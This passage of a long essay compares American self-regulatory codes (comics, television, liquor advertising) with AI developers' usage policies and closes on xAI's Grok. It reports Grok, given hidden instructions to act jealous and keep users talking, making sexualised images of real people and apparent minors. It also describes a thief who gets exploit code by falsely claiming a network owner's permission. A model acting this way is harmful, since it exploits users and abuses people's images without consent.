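The association began discussing another revision in 1982, partly because it had nearly run out of printed copies of the 1971 code. Archie wanted to keep the 1971 rules, and Marvel was willing to. Harvey wanted new ones but warned against "meaningless liberalization". DC called the 1971 code an embarrassment and said it might drop the seal, which gave it a strong position in the negotiations.

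The 1989 code largely followed DC's wishes. It had a public statement of broad principles and detailed guidelines that the association kept secret. Publishers had to treat characters' sexual orientation with sensitivity, whereas the 1954 code had banned any hint of "sex perversion". The new code also explicitly allowed members to publish comics without the seal or a review, as they were already doing. Members were supposed to tell distributors about adult content and keep such comics off the newsstands, but they faced no penalty for publishing them through comic shops.

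Marvel left in 2001 and introduced its own ratings. Greenberger, who had moved to Marvel from DC, attended the meeting where Marvel's president told DC and Archie about the decision. He remembers the meeting as theatre at the other members' expense. Bongo, which published the Simpsons comics, left in 2010. DC announced in January 2011 that it was dropping the seal, and Archie did the same a day later. The Comics Journal's *John Goldwater, the Comics Code Authority, and Archie* reports that Archie had stopped submitting its comics at least a year earlier.

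Little of the association remained by the time they left. Bleeding Cool's *The Comics Code's Last Executive Director* reports from tax returns that it took in about $38,000 a year from 2006 to 2008 and spent about $44,000. Murphy had started with more than twice that much in 1954, even before adjusting for inflation. The firm that managed the association stopped doing so in 2009. Bleeding Cool found no evidence of formal reviews after that, but The Comics Journal cites a trade magazine's report that Munter, by then Holly Munter Koenig, kept looking at DC's comics in her own time during 2010.

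### Publishers' own labels

Each publisher now decides what to print and how to label it. Comic shops and booksellers decide what to stock and, in some cases, whom to sell it to. Unlike American films and video games, comics have no common ratings board, so a parent has to learn what each company's labels mean. Archie relies mostly on its reputation. Reason's *The Comics Code Goes Cold* remarks that nobody needs a seal to know what is in an Archie comic. Dell said the same about its own comics in 1955.

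Greenberger thinks publishers should use the same labels as video games, both to inform parents and to protect themselves from campaigners. He notes that collected editions sold in bookshops often carried no label, so a relative could easily buy one that was unsuitable for a child. Nyberg sees an advantage in the end of the common code, because readers and artists have little legal recourse when an industry censors itself but can go to court when the government censors them.

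### Competition or a lost purpose

Competition weakened the code most in the 1980s. New publishers used comic shops to bypass the wholesalers and sell comics that the code prohibited, and DC and Marvel followed them into that market. DC then threatened to leave the code, which helped bring about a revision of its rules. A publisher with no competitors might also have started an adult line once it saw that adults were buying comics, but it would not have had to compete with Eclipse, and its editors could not have cited a rival's work.

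Competition explains the final exits less well. Marvel was already making half its sales through the direct market in 1985, yet it kept the seal for another sixteen years. Staying in the association restricted it little, because it could sell its adult comics without the seal. The seal was still of some use on newsstands, and Deverell argues that it gave publishers some protection from the conservative campaigners of the 1980s. By 2001 few general shops stocked comics, so publishers had few wholesalers left to satisfy. They also faced no serious threat of a new censorship law.

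The film code broke down when established theatre chains began to take unsealed films. The decline of the Comics Code did not require wholesalers to accept unsealed comics, because most of the trade moved to shops that had never asked for a seal. Publishers eventually stopped paying for one.

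## Two broadcasting codes: the television code and the liquor advertising ban

American television stations gave up their shared code in 1983 after an antitrust case. At the time, stations that subscribed to it still had most of the audience. Competition did much more to end the distillers' ban on broadcast advertising. Sales of spirits had been falling for years when one company broke the ban in 1996, and the industry repealed it within months. The big television networks continued to refuse liquor commercials.

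### What the television code covered

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the trade association for American radio and television, failed in an early attempt at voluntary regulation. In 1926 the federal government lost its power to assign radio frequencies, and stations began to interfere with one another's signals. The NAB asked all 536 stations to keep to their old wavelengths and hours, but only 150 agreed, according to MacCarthy's *Broadcast Self-Regulation* (1995). The interference continued until Congress passed a new radio law the next year.

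The television code began, like the film code, with a threat from Congress. In May 1951 Senator William Benton proposed a citizens' board that would report each year on how well broadcasters were serving the public. The broadcasters' association, then called the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, started drafting a code in July, and it took effect in March 1952. *The Television Code* (1952) has sections on education, children, decency, news, religion and advertising. It borrowed from the radio and film codes. Stations were not to make violence or illicit sex attractive, and had to show that both led to punishment. The code also limited advertising.

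Any station could subscribe to the code, whether or not it belonged to the association. By 1978 more than 65% of commercial stations had subscribed, and they accounted for about 85% of viewing, according to Greene (1982) in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, the ruling that led to the code's end. Support was strongest among affiliates, the local stations that carry a network's programmes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (1979) reports that more than 93% of affiliates in the fifty largest markets subscribed.

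### A weak penalty

The association could suspend a station that broke the code. A suspended station lost the right to display the Seal of Good Practice, but it could keep broadcasting because it had its own transmitter. A film without a seal still needed a theatre to show it, and a comic without one needed a wholesaler to distribute it.

The code office had about $770,000 a year and checked a sample of each station's records for one or two five-day periods. Greene still concluded that the code worked. He cited a code official's testimony that stations did not want to be known for opposing a good system, and a 1965 survey in which some advertisers said they preferred subscribing stations. Advertisers had less choice. The association had told another agency that national advertisers needed to follow the code to get their commercials onto the networks.

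Stations also had a reason to comply with the code that was unrelated to the seal. They had to renew their licences with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which required them to serve the public interest. In several renewal decisions, the commission noted with approval that a station had kept to the code's limits on commercials. In 1963 it proposed making those limits compulsory for every station, but it dropped the plan after broadcasters objected and the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop it. For a time, though, FCC staff used the limits to decide which renewals they could approve themselves.

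The code was weaker where restraint would have cost broadcasters a lot of money. Cigarette commercials brought in about a tenth of broadcast advertising revenue in the 1960s, and MacCarthy thinks this is why the association never restricted them. Congress eventually banned the commercials.

### Why a limit on commercials can raise prices

The Justice Department sued the NAB on 14 June 1979. It challenged three groups of advertising rules and none of the programme standards.

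| Rule | What it required | Greene's decision, March 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limits | In prime time, affiliates could carry 9½ minutes of commercials an hour, plus 30 seconds of promotions, and independent stations 14 minutes. At most other times the limit was 16 minutes | Needs a trial |
| Interruptions | In prime time, affiliates could generally interrupt an hour-long programme four times, with up to four commercials in a row | Needs a trial |
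| Multiple products | A commercial shorter than 60 seconds could not advertise two unrelated products | Illegal |

The government argued that the rules raised the price of advertising time by making it scarce. Suppose, for example, that every station in a city sells 12 minutes of commercials an hour at $1,000 a minute, earning $12,000. The stations then agree to sell only 10 minutes. Advertisers bid against one another for the remaining time, and the price rises to $1,300 a minute. Each station now earns $13,000 an hour for showing fewer commercials. The stations earn more under the agreement as long as the price rises by more than 20%.

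A station that went back to 12 minutes while the others kept to 10 could earn nearly $15,600. If every station did the same, they would all be back at $12,000. Stations had the same temptation to cheat as film studios, but a limit on commercials could make the whole industry richer. The Production Code, by contrast, required studios to give up films that audiences would have paid to see. That difference may be one reason so many stations subscribed to a code with such a weak penalty.

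The rules on interruptions worked less directly. In a prime-time hour, an affiliate could run four commercials in each of four interruptions and three in a break between programmes, for a total of 19. Those commercials had to average 30 seconds to fill its 9½ minutes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) concluded that the rules had in effect set a 30-second minimum, because a station selling shorter commercials would run out of slots before it ran out of time.

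The multiple-product rule forced advertisers that wanted to present two products in 30 seconds to buy 60, which could cost well over $100,000 more on a popular network programme. The rule hurt small companies most, because a firm with one successful product could not use the last ten seconds of its commercial to introduce another, while a larger rival that could afford a full minute could advertise several.

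### Judge Greene's ruling and the settlement

American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. Courts judge other agreements by asking whether they harm competition. On 3 March 1982 Harold Greene, a federal judge in Washington, put the multiple-product rule in the first category because the rule artificially increased demand for advertising time.

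Greene was more cautious about the other rules. Airtime is limited, and the FCC expected stations not to fill too much of it with commercials, so advertising time might have been just as scarce without the code. He suggested ways to find out at a trial. If stations outside the code charged less for similar time, the government's case would be stronger. If they carried no more commercials than subscribers did, the code probably did not limit supply.

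Motive was also in dispute. In 1963 the code's staff had written that a proposed change to prime time offered "obvious revenue opportunities for all". Association officials swore that they had only wanted to protect viewers from too much advertising.

The NAB's main defences were that the code was voluntary and that it served the public. Greene rejected the first because subscribers were contractually obliged to follow the code and the association monitored and enforced it. He added that price-fixing is usually voluntary too, in the sense that no participant could sue another for breaking the agreement. The Supreme Court had ruled out the second defence in 1978, when it held that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself would be bad for the public. Only Congress can make that exception. The NAB cited Judge Bright's 1946 decision, in which he considered the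 purpose of the film distributors' agreement and called it reasonable, but Greene said that decision dealt with a different legal question.

The two sides settled in July, before trial, so no court decided whether the time limits had raised prices. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982) took effect on 23 November and prohibited the NAB for ten years from setting or suggesting limits on the amount, length or placement of commercials. Each broadcaster could still set its own limits, and broadcasters could still lobby together for a law that would bind them all.

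### Why the programme standards went too

The settlement did not touch the code's rules on violence, sex or news, but in January 1983 the NAB dissolved the whole code.

An earlier case had made the programme standards legally risky. In 1974 a congressional committee demanded action on television violence, and the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, urged the networks to keep the early evening suitable for families. The NAB added such a rule to its code the next year. CBS moved Norman Lear's comedy *All in the Family* to a later hour, and Lear and other television writers and producers sued. In November 1976 a federal judge in California ruled that Wiley had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by pressuring broadcasters into a policy they did not want. The judge barred the NAB from enforcing the rule and added that broadcasters had no right to run the airwaves jointly.

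An appeals court overturned the decision in 1979 because the FCC should have considered the matter first. In September 1983 the commission found that Wiley had not coerced anyone, but by then the code no longer existed.

Industries usually adopt codes because they fear regulation, but after this case, a regulator's threat that made broadcasters agree to a rule might also give a court grounds to strike it down. MacCarthy thinks the two cases made broadcasters wary of any code with central enforcement, even though Greene had not outlawed such codes in general. He also points to a less interventionist FCC and to broadcasters' growing belief that they deserved the same free-speech rights as newspapers. In the payoff model, legal costs made the code more expensive to keep just as pL, the expected cost of new legislation, was falling.

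The networks kept their own standards departments, so programmes still had some rules after the code ended. Pressure on advertisers had also worked. In 1976 a coalition that included the national parent-teacher association began publicising which companies advertised on violent programmes and threatened a boycott. The networks cancelled their weaker action series and added no new ones for the 1977–78 season. Action series returned in the mid-1980s, but the coalition had stopped campaigning by then, so their return cannot be blamed entirely on the end of the code.

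In late 1990 Congress passed a three-year antitrust exemption so that broadcasters and cable companies could agree on standards for violence. Networks had told the bill's sponsor, Senator Paul Simon, that antitrust law kept them from meeting to write such standards. The NAB had published new programme principles that June, with much the same rules on violence as the old code, but it stressed that it would not interpret or enforce them. In 1993 the Justice Department advised that the industry could continue to cooperate on violence without an exemption. The networks' legal fears may have been exaggerated, or a convenient reason for doing nothing.

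The idea of a broadcasting code returned in 2004, when the government was threatening stricter rules on indecency. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2004) reported that the NAB was considering a new code, with the support of the FCC's chairman, Michael Powell.

### Was it a missed chance?

Minow and Minow, in *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon* (2023), describe the case as a missed opportunity. Newton Minow had chaired the FCC under President Kennedy, and his daughter Martha is a law professor. They argue that the lawsuit discouraged broadcasters from regulating themselves and led some to air advertisements that the code would have rejected. They want social media companies to draw up shared rules, with antitrust exemptions if necessary. (They date the suit to 1970, nine years too early.)

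In 1974 the FCC decided against limiting commercials on children's programmes because the code already did so, and the settlement later cancelled the code's limit. But in 1963 broadcasters had fought to stop the government from making their advertising limits binding on every station, because they wanted rules that a station could leave.

The government argued that viewers did not need the code. A station that showed too many commercials would lose its audience to another station, or to cable and videotape, which were then spreading. If that failed, the FCC, which had no financial interest in the price of advertising, could set a limit. Greene thought he did not need to decide whether this prediction was right. The prediction is weakest for children's programmes, since young children are unlikely to change channels because of the advertising.

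In *Self-Regulation and the Media*, Campbell (1999) reviewed codes in broadcasting, films, comics, video games and alcohol advertising, and concluded that self-regulation rarely achieves what its supporters claim, though it has sometimes usefully supplemented government rules. The television code fits that conclusion. It depended on the FCC's power to refuse licence renewals, and it mixed rules that protected viewers with rules that may have enriched broadcasters. If the NAB had dropped the advertising rules earlier, the Justice Department would have had no case against the rest of the code.

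### The distillers' ban

Distillers gave up radio advertising in 1936 and television advertising in 1948. Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, had ended only in 1933, and the distillers hoped to placate people who had opposed its repeal. Brewers and winemakers met less hostility and adopted no such ban. From 1939 the NAB's radio code also prohibited commercials for hard liquor, so for a time the liquor and broadcasting industries both had rules against them.

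By the 1990s the distillers had reason to regret the advertising ban. Thomas Hemphill reports in the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (1998) that American sales of spirits fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996. Spirits' share of the alcohol market dropped from 44% to 29% between 1970 and 1995, while beer's rose from 45% to 59%. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995. Distillers complained that this was unfair, because standard servings of beer, wine and spirits contain the same amount of alcohol.

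The ban was probably not the main cause of the decline. Industry analysts also blamed healthier habits, stricter drink-driving laws and a shift in taste away from strong drinks. Whiskey accounted for most of the loss, while vodka, rum and tequila were gaining market share under the same ban. The FTC had found no reliable evidence that advertising significantly affects how much people drink. But a commercial could still help a distiller by winning customers from brewers or other distillers.

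### Seagram's commercials

In the autumn of 1995, executives at Seagram, one of the largest distillers, discussed a 27-page memorandum on breaking the ban. It described how television had helped other products, from cameras to nicotine patches, take sales from their competitors. It also warned that stations might refuse liquor commercials for fear of criticism or regulation. Seagram chose to begin advertising quietly on cable and local stations.

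Seagram's first commercial, for Crown Royal whiskey, ran in March 1996 during a little-watched equestrian event on cable. In June it ran on an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas, and attracted national attention. Domecq, an importer, had broken the ban earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* notes that the company had advertised brandy on Spanish-language television for years with much less controversy. By October, Seagram was also advertising on radio, and two other companies were preparing to follow.

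President Clinton criticised the commercials in his radio address of 15 June and asked Seagram to return to the ban. Congressman Joseph Kennedy proposed a law against broadcast advertising of spirits, but it stalled. FCC chairman Reed Hundt called the commercials "a troubling new development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996). The FCC did not regulate advertising, but it licensed the stations that carried it.

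On 7 November 1996 the policy board of the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States, the industry's trade association, voted unanimously to repeal the ban. The eight members represented about 90% of the spirits sold in the country. Clinton told the industry to "get back on the ban", but he had little power to make it comply. That May the Supreme Court had struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices, which made a federal advertising ban harder to defend. An FTC official said it would be difficult to justify treating liquor differently from beer. In July 1997 the FCC split two to two on whether to open an inquiry.

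Competition explains this repeal better than it explains the end of the television code. The distillers were losing ground to beer, and once Seagram was advertising, its competitors had to consider what they would lose by staying off the air. The weak threat of legislation made abandoning the ban less risky, but it gave distillers no new reason to advertise.

### The networks' refusal

ABC, CBS and Fox immediately announced that they would not take liquor commercials. Hemphill says NBC left the decision to station managers but advised against accepting them, while the Minnesota Daily reported that all four networks had refused. ESPN, MTV and other large cable channels also refused. Some radio groups that had been running liquor commercials without listener complaints stopped. Black Entertainment Television (BET) was one of the few national channels to accept them.

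Distillers had repealed their own ban, but outlets could still refuse to sell them airtime. In the payoff model, s, the share of outlets refusing, was still high. Comics wholesalers had used the seal as a simple way to decide what to carry, but the networks could recognise a whiskey commercial without a seal or shared rule, and they had their own reasons to turn it down.

According to Hemphill's article in *Regulation*, the networks refused liquor commercials because they feared the ads would provoke a public outcry and lead to restrictions on beer commercials, which were worth far more to them than liquor advertising was likely to be. BET's chairman, Robert Johnson, thought the networks did not want to anger Hundt while the FCC was deciding whether to charge broadcasters for new digital channels. The commission gave them the channels for free in April 1997, at an estimated cost to the government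 of up to $10 billion. The networks were still refusing liquor commercials a year later, so the channels cannot have been their only reason.

Antitrust law allowed these refusals as long as each network decided for itself. Greene's 1982 judgment had preserved the same freedom for individual broadcasters. The networks had similar interests, so they could reach the same policy without an agreement.

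Seagram worked around them, and by April 1998 stations in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets had carried its commercials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram to Continue TV-Radio Advertising*. Many were independent stations in smaller markets and probably had less beer advertising to lose.

NBC was the first big network to change its policy, agreeing in December 2001 to run liquor commercials late in the evening. It gave up the plan in March 2002 after members of Congress and medical groups objected. Liquor commercials became common on the broadcast networks only in the 2010s. By then cable channels had carried them for years without provoking a federal ban, which probably made the risk look smaller, and the networks were competing with cable and the internet for advertising money.

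## What AI usage policies forbid and who can enforce them

After the distillers repealed their advertising ban, each television network decided for itself whether to take liquor commercials. Each AI developer likewise writes its own content rules. But these usage policies mainly restrict customers, whereas the Production Code restricted what studios could put in their own films.

### From the written rule to the answer

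A usage policy is part of the contract between a developer and the people who use its models, and a customer who breaks it can lose access. A model specification describes how the model itself should behave, including what it should refuse. Kevin Klyman's early summary, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Stanford CRFM, 2024), points out that model specifications go well beyond usage policies. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but do not prohibit customers from producing rude content.

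Developers use training and filters to put these rules into practice. In one common training method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones those people prefer. Klyman's full study, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), notes that Meta used this method to make its Llama 2 model less likely to help with crime, hateful content and unqualified professional advice, all of which its usage policy also covered. Filters separately block some requests or answers.

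As the last layer of enforcement, companies can act against accounts. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes a mix of automated detection and human review. Anthropic may warn customers, slow their access, suspend their accounts, or close them.

These layers can give different results for the same request. Suppose someone asks Anthropic's model, Claude, to find a weakness in a company's network and write code that exploits it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows this only with the network owner's permission. If the company's own security manager asks, the request is within the policy, but a filter may still block it. Anthropic tells customers that a block does not necessarily mean they have broken the rules, and security professionals can apply for access with adjusted safeguards.

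A thief could send the same words and falsely claim to be the security manager. The model may treat his claim as true and the filter may let the answer through, even though he is breaking the policy. Anthropic can close his account if it finds out, but he will already have the code. Joseph Breen's office did not have this problem, because a film's content was the same for every viewer.

A company's documents can also contradict each other. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, describes internal guidelines that permitted conversations Meta's stated policies prohibited. Meta's spokesman called the examples erroneous and said the company had removed them. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported that in January 2026 xAI's chatbot, Grok, made sexualised images of minors in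 apparent violation of xAI's usage policy.

### What five developers prohibit

In 2024, Klyman's study of 30 developers found 127 different restrictions in their policies. The large American developers still disagree on many points.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates Anthropic's current policy to 12 November. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, covers Grok. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is the oldest of the dated policies. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* applies to Llama 3, an older family of models that anyone can download, and a separate policy covers the newer models Meta runs for customers online.

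| Developer and date | Explicit sexual content, adults only | Weapons | Political campaigns | Training rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No general ban; bans sexual violence and non-consensual content | Bans development, purchase and use, including conventional weapons | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Banned |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Banned, including erotic chat | Bans design, production and targeting software | Bans deception, but not campaigning in general | Banned without permission |
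| Google, December 2024 | Banned if made for pornography or sexual gratification | No separate rule; bans violence and illegal activity | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | No rule in this policy |
| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | No general ban; bans sexual images of real people | Bans biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction | No separate rule | Banned |
| Meta, for Llama 3 | Bans sexual solicitation | Bans guns, illegal weapons and military use | No separate rule; bans disinformation | No rule in this policy |

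All five ban illegal activity and the sexual exploitation of children, so a use can be forbidden even if no specific rule covers it. A developer can also train its model to refuse requests that the policy allows.

The column on campaigns shows that close competitors can have very different rules. Anthropic once banned all lobbying and campaign content. In August 2025 it announced that it was revisiting those restrictions, and its current rules target deception, such as fake endorsements or false information about voting. OpenAI still bans campaigning and lobbying outright. A campaign manager who wants help with an honest leaflet therefore has a reason to choose Anthropic over OpenAI.

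OpenAI says it bans using its models' answers to train rivals because a new model trained this way can gain the original models' abilities without their safeguards. The ban also protects OpenAI's business, and Klyman found that developers used their policies to keep competitors from benefiting from their models.

Several developers reserve the right to make exceptions. OpenAI can exempt a particular partner for a particular use, and Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with some government customers. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, and for cases where the public benefit is much greater than the harm. An AI developer can make an exception in a contract, whereas the film association's board had to vote on the one it made for *The Pawnbroker* in 1965.

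### How the policies differ from the older codes

An AI developer can rewrite its usage policy in a day, whereas a studio that wanted to change the Production Code had to persuade its competitors. OpenAI's list of changes has 14 dated entries between February 2021 and October 2026, while the Comics Code was fully revised twice in 57 years. The entries are a rough measure of change, because some only reorganise or clarify the text. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a revision that simplified the wording without adding rules or changing enforcement.

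OpenAI's first system was closer to Breen's. Companies that built products on its models had to submit them for approval before launch. In October 2022 OpenAI let companies launch without waiting for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register and relied on monitoring. Its current policy requires advance approval for a few uses, including national security work and services that give others direct access to its models.

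Advance approval works best for a limited number of finished products. Breen's staff approved a few hundred films a year and could watch each one in full. A model writes a new answer to every request, so nobody can review each answer before the user sees it. The developer can only test how the model tends to behave and look for misuse afterwards.

AI models also have no shared seal of approval like the Production Code's, which a theatre manager could look for. To judge whether a chatbot is acceptable, an app store has to read its policy and test it. Rival developers can do the same, but they cannot see how often a competitor closes accounts or overlooks violations, and Klyman found that developers rarely publish much about enforcement. This leaves them with the uncertainty about rivals' compliance that Maitland described.

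Finally, the Production Code dealt mostly with morals and taste, while an AI usage policy may ban both erotic stories and biological weapons. The formal penalty for breaking either rule may be the same, losing an account, but the commercial pressures on the two rules are very different. The extra demand for forbidden content, m in the payoff model, could be large for erotica. Few paying customers want help with a biological weapon, and one attack could bring legislation that costs a developer far more than it earned from those customers.

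### Will the rules erode faster or more slowly?

These rules are probably weaker than the film code. An AI developer can lose customers to rivals that never accepted the same limits, and no trade association can fine it for relaxing its rules. It can also loosen them without announcing anything, by training the model to refuse less often or by enforcing the policy less strictly, whereas United Artists had to defy its own trade association in public.

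But AI developers each set their own policies, so there is no common code to collapse. Each successful film without a Production Code seal made the seal less useful to the studios that still wanted it, whereas if one AI developer allows erotica, the other developers' policies remain in force. Antitrust law helped end the television code, but it doesn't stop a developer from setting its own rules independently. The developer's model also produces the forbidden content, which makes it harder for the company to put all the blame on a customer.

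The television networks' refusal of liquor commercials partly protected their beer advertising, which suggests that a rule is more likely to last when it protects a company's revenue. A developer that earns most of its money from cautious business customers therefore has more reason to keep a ban on sexual content than one that depends on individual subscribers. Most bans on weapons work lose developers little revenue, so they should survive even without support from competitors. Military work is the exception, because governments are willing to pay for it.

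### Who can refuse an AI product

An AI company depends on other businesses to reach its customers. Apple and Google can remove its app from their stores, and payment companies can stop processing its subscriptions. A developer that rents computing power also depends on a cloud company, and business customers can switch to another provider.

The payoff model gives an idea of how much power this could create. Suppose a chatbot company earns 60% of its revenue through app stores and would lose all of that revenue if the stores removed its app. If relaxing a rule led to removal, the company would earn more only if its other revenue rose by more than 150%.

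When payment companies pressed Steam to remove some sexual games in July 2025, its owner, Valve, also added a rule against content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks. Valve's rules now depend partly on standards that other companies write.

Civitai, a website where people share AI image models, banned several kinds of sexual content in April 2025 to satisfy payment companies. Its card processor dropped it the next month anyway, because the site still allowed other legal adult material. Civitai depended on the processor far more than the reverse. Small comics publishers were in much the same position with their wholesalers.

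In both cases the gatekeepers objected to sexual material and had their own reputations to consider. Neither case shows that a payment company would examine how well a developer guards against cyberattacks or biological weapons. A card company can recognise a pornographic website fairly easily, but judging a model's safeguards takes technical knowledge and access that it doesn't have.

Cloud companies are better placed to do that. They have their own usage policies, and Google (2025) forbids its cloud customers to violate other people's legal rights or to let their users do so. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they are in use. For fifteen of them, at least one large provider already had the underlying technology in commercial service. But Ansari found that this readiness holds only when the company running the model cooperates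 and the user has limited skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a state running a model for its own purposes.

Monitoring how a model is used is also harder than monitoring how it is trained. Training usually involves a few large customers that a cloud company can identify, while a model in use may receive enormous numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. Reading them all would intrude on users' privacy.

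Some distributors compete with the AI companies whose products they can refuse to carry. Google runs an app store and a cloud business and also sells its own models, so its position is rather like that of the film studios that owned theatres. If it removed a rival's chatbot, the rival could accuse it of using a content rule to suppress competition. Distributors also have less reason to refuse a product from their own company. The social network X, for example, offers Grok, and the same company owns both.

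Business and government customers can push for stricter or looser rules. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website probably wants it to be stricter than the usage policy requires, since customers will blame the bank for anything offensive it says. A government agency may want fewer restrictions, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have left room in their policies to negotiate with agencies.

A developer may also yield to pressure before any gatekeeper acts. In January 2026, xAI blocked Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) attributes the change to widespread criticism.

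### Open-weight models as entrants

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own equipment and alter it. Meta attached a usage policy to Llama 3 and gives an address for reporting violations. But when someone runs a downloaded copy, Meta cannot see what it produces and has no account to suspend. Meta could sue over a breach of the licence if it learned of one.

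Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. Its licence allows people to modify and redistribute it, subject to a usage policy, according to Baseten, a company that hosts models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta trained it on the output of a larger model, Muse Spark, and designed it for local use. Meta also offers Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. That is far too large for an ordinary home computer, so most users will need a hosting company, which can set its own rules.

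Open-weight models make it much cheaper to enter the market for content that large developers refuse. Suppose an established chatbot earns 100. A newcomer without restrictions loses 90% of the outlets but earns 50% more in the rest, so it makes 15. It would stay out if it had to spend 80 to train its own model, but it will enter if it can download one and spend only 5 on computers. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a strict policy at every large developer would not keep such products off the market.

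Some evidence of this demand comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. It reported in December 2025 that roleplay made up about half of the text its customers processed with open-weight models. Much roleplay isn't sexual and would not break any large developer's rules, so the figure is only an upper limit on the erotic share. It also excludes models people run on their own computers.

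The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. That gap hardly matters for erotic fiction, which last year's models can already write, but it matters more for cyberattacks or weapons, where a more capable model can give more dangerous help. A closed developer's refusal delays access to that help, but the benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

Altering a downloaded model can remove its built-in safeguards, but Ansari notes that controls outside the model can survive. A company that sells access to an altered model still needs to take payments and may need a cloud host or an app store, so gatekeepers can pressure it as they did Civitai. A person who runs a small model at home needs none of these services. By contrast, even the underground comics of the 1960s needed shops to sell them, and the sellers could be prosecuted.

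## Sexual content at xAI and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

In 2025 both xAI and OpenAI moved towards giving adults more sexual content. xAI, an entrant far behind its rivals, moved fast. By January 2026 its chatbot, Grok, was making sexual images of real people without their consent. OpenAI, whose ChatGPT led the market, promised erotica for verified adults by December 2025 and then postponed it twice. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date.

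### Grok's companions and "spicy" mode

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and promoted Grok as ruder and less "woke" than its competitors. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes an early promise that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

Sexual content became part of Grok in 2025. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, gives the fullest account, based on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X. That spring, xAI asked the staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and disturbing material. Musk left his government post in May and began spending most of his time at xAI. In meetings he promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", which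 recorded how long people spent talking to Grok.

xAI also changed how it trained the model. It had told the people who labelled Grok's answers to skip sexual material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer it had dropped that instruction, and one team regularly trained Grok on explicit conversations.

In July 2025 xAI released Ani, an animated companion in a lace choker and short black dress. xAI gave the model hidden instructions to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's undivided adoration. It instructed other companions to revive a conversation whenever it stalled. In August it released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting.

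Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that reviews media for families, assessed Grok in January and found that its companions offered explicit roleplay with game-like features. Users could reach higher relationship levels and keep up daily "streaks" to unlock special clothing, and the app sent notifications inviting them to continue a sexual scene. In long conversations, companions designed for teenagers began giving explicit answers in the adult companions' voices.

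A permissive rule is also harder to enforce than a ban. A ban on all nudity only requires a filter to recognise nudity, but a rule that allows nudity of imaginary adults also requires it to judge whether the person is real and how old they look. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, made this point in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, where some xAI workers said they had come across AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

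### The images of real people

In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, the social network that Musk also owns. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph of a real person. Users asked it to put women in bikinis or sexual poses, and it often did. Musk also asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini. He called the result "perfect", according to Masnick and Bode on the technology blog Techdirt.

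The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that often criticises Musk, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December, or about three a second. It estimated that 23,000 of them appeared to show children; The Independent gives 25,000. Both numbers are estimates, and an image that appears to show a child may not meet the legal definition of child abuse material. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors.

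The company had months of warning. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety staff at X repeatedly told managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator had been seeing requests to "undress" people since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. X's existing filters were little help because they looked for child abuse material by comparing pictures with a database of known illegal images, which would not contain a newly edited photograph.

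xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users. Critics replied that it was now charging for the abuse. It then blocked Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothes, and X announced similar limits for places where such images were illegal. The Post found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit images still on the service.

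In March 2026 Musk described a new standard for Grok Imagine, the company's image and video tool, which would allow anything that an R-rated film could show. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the remark. The comparison works for invented characters but not for the people in the January images, who, unlike actors in an R-rated film, had not agreed to appear.

### How much Grok gained

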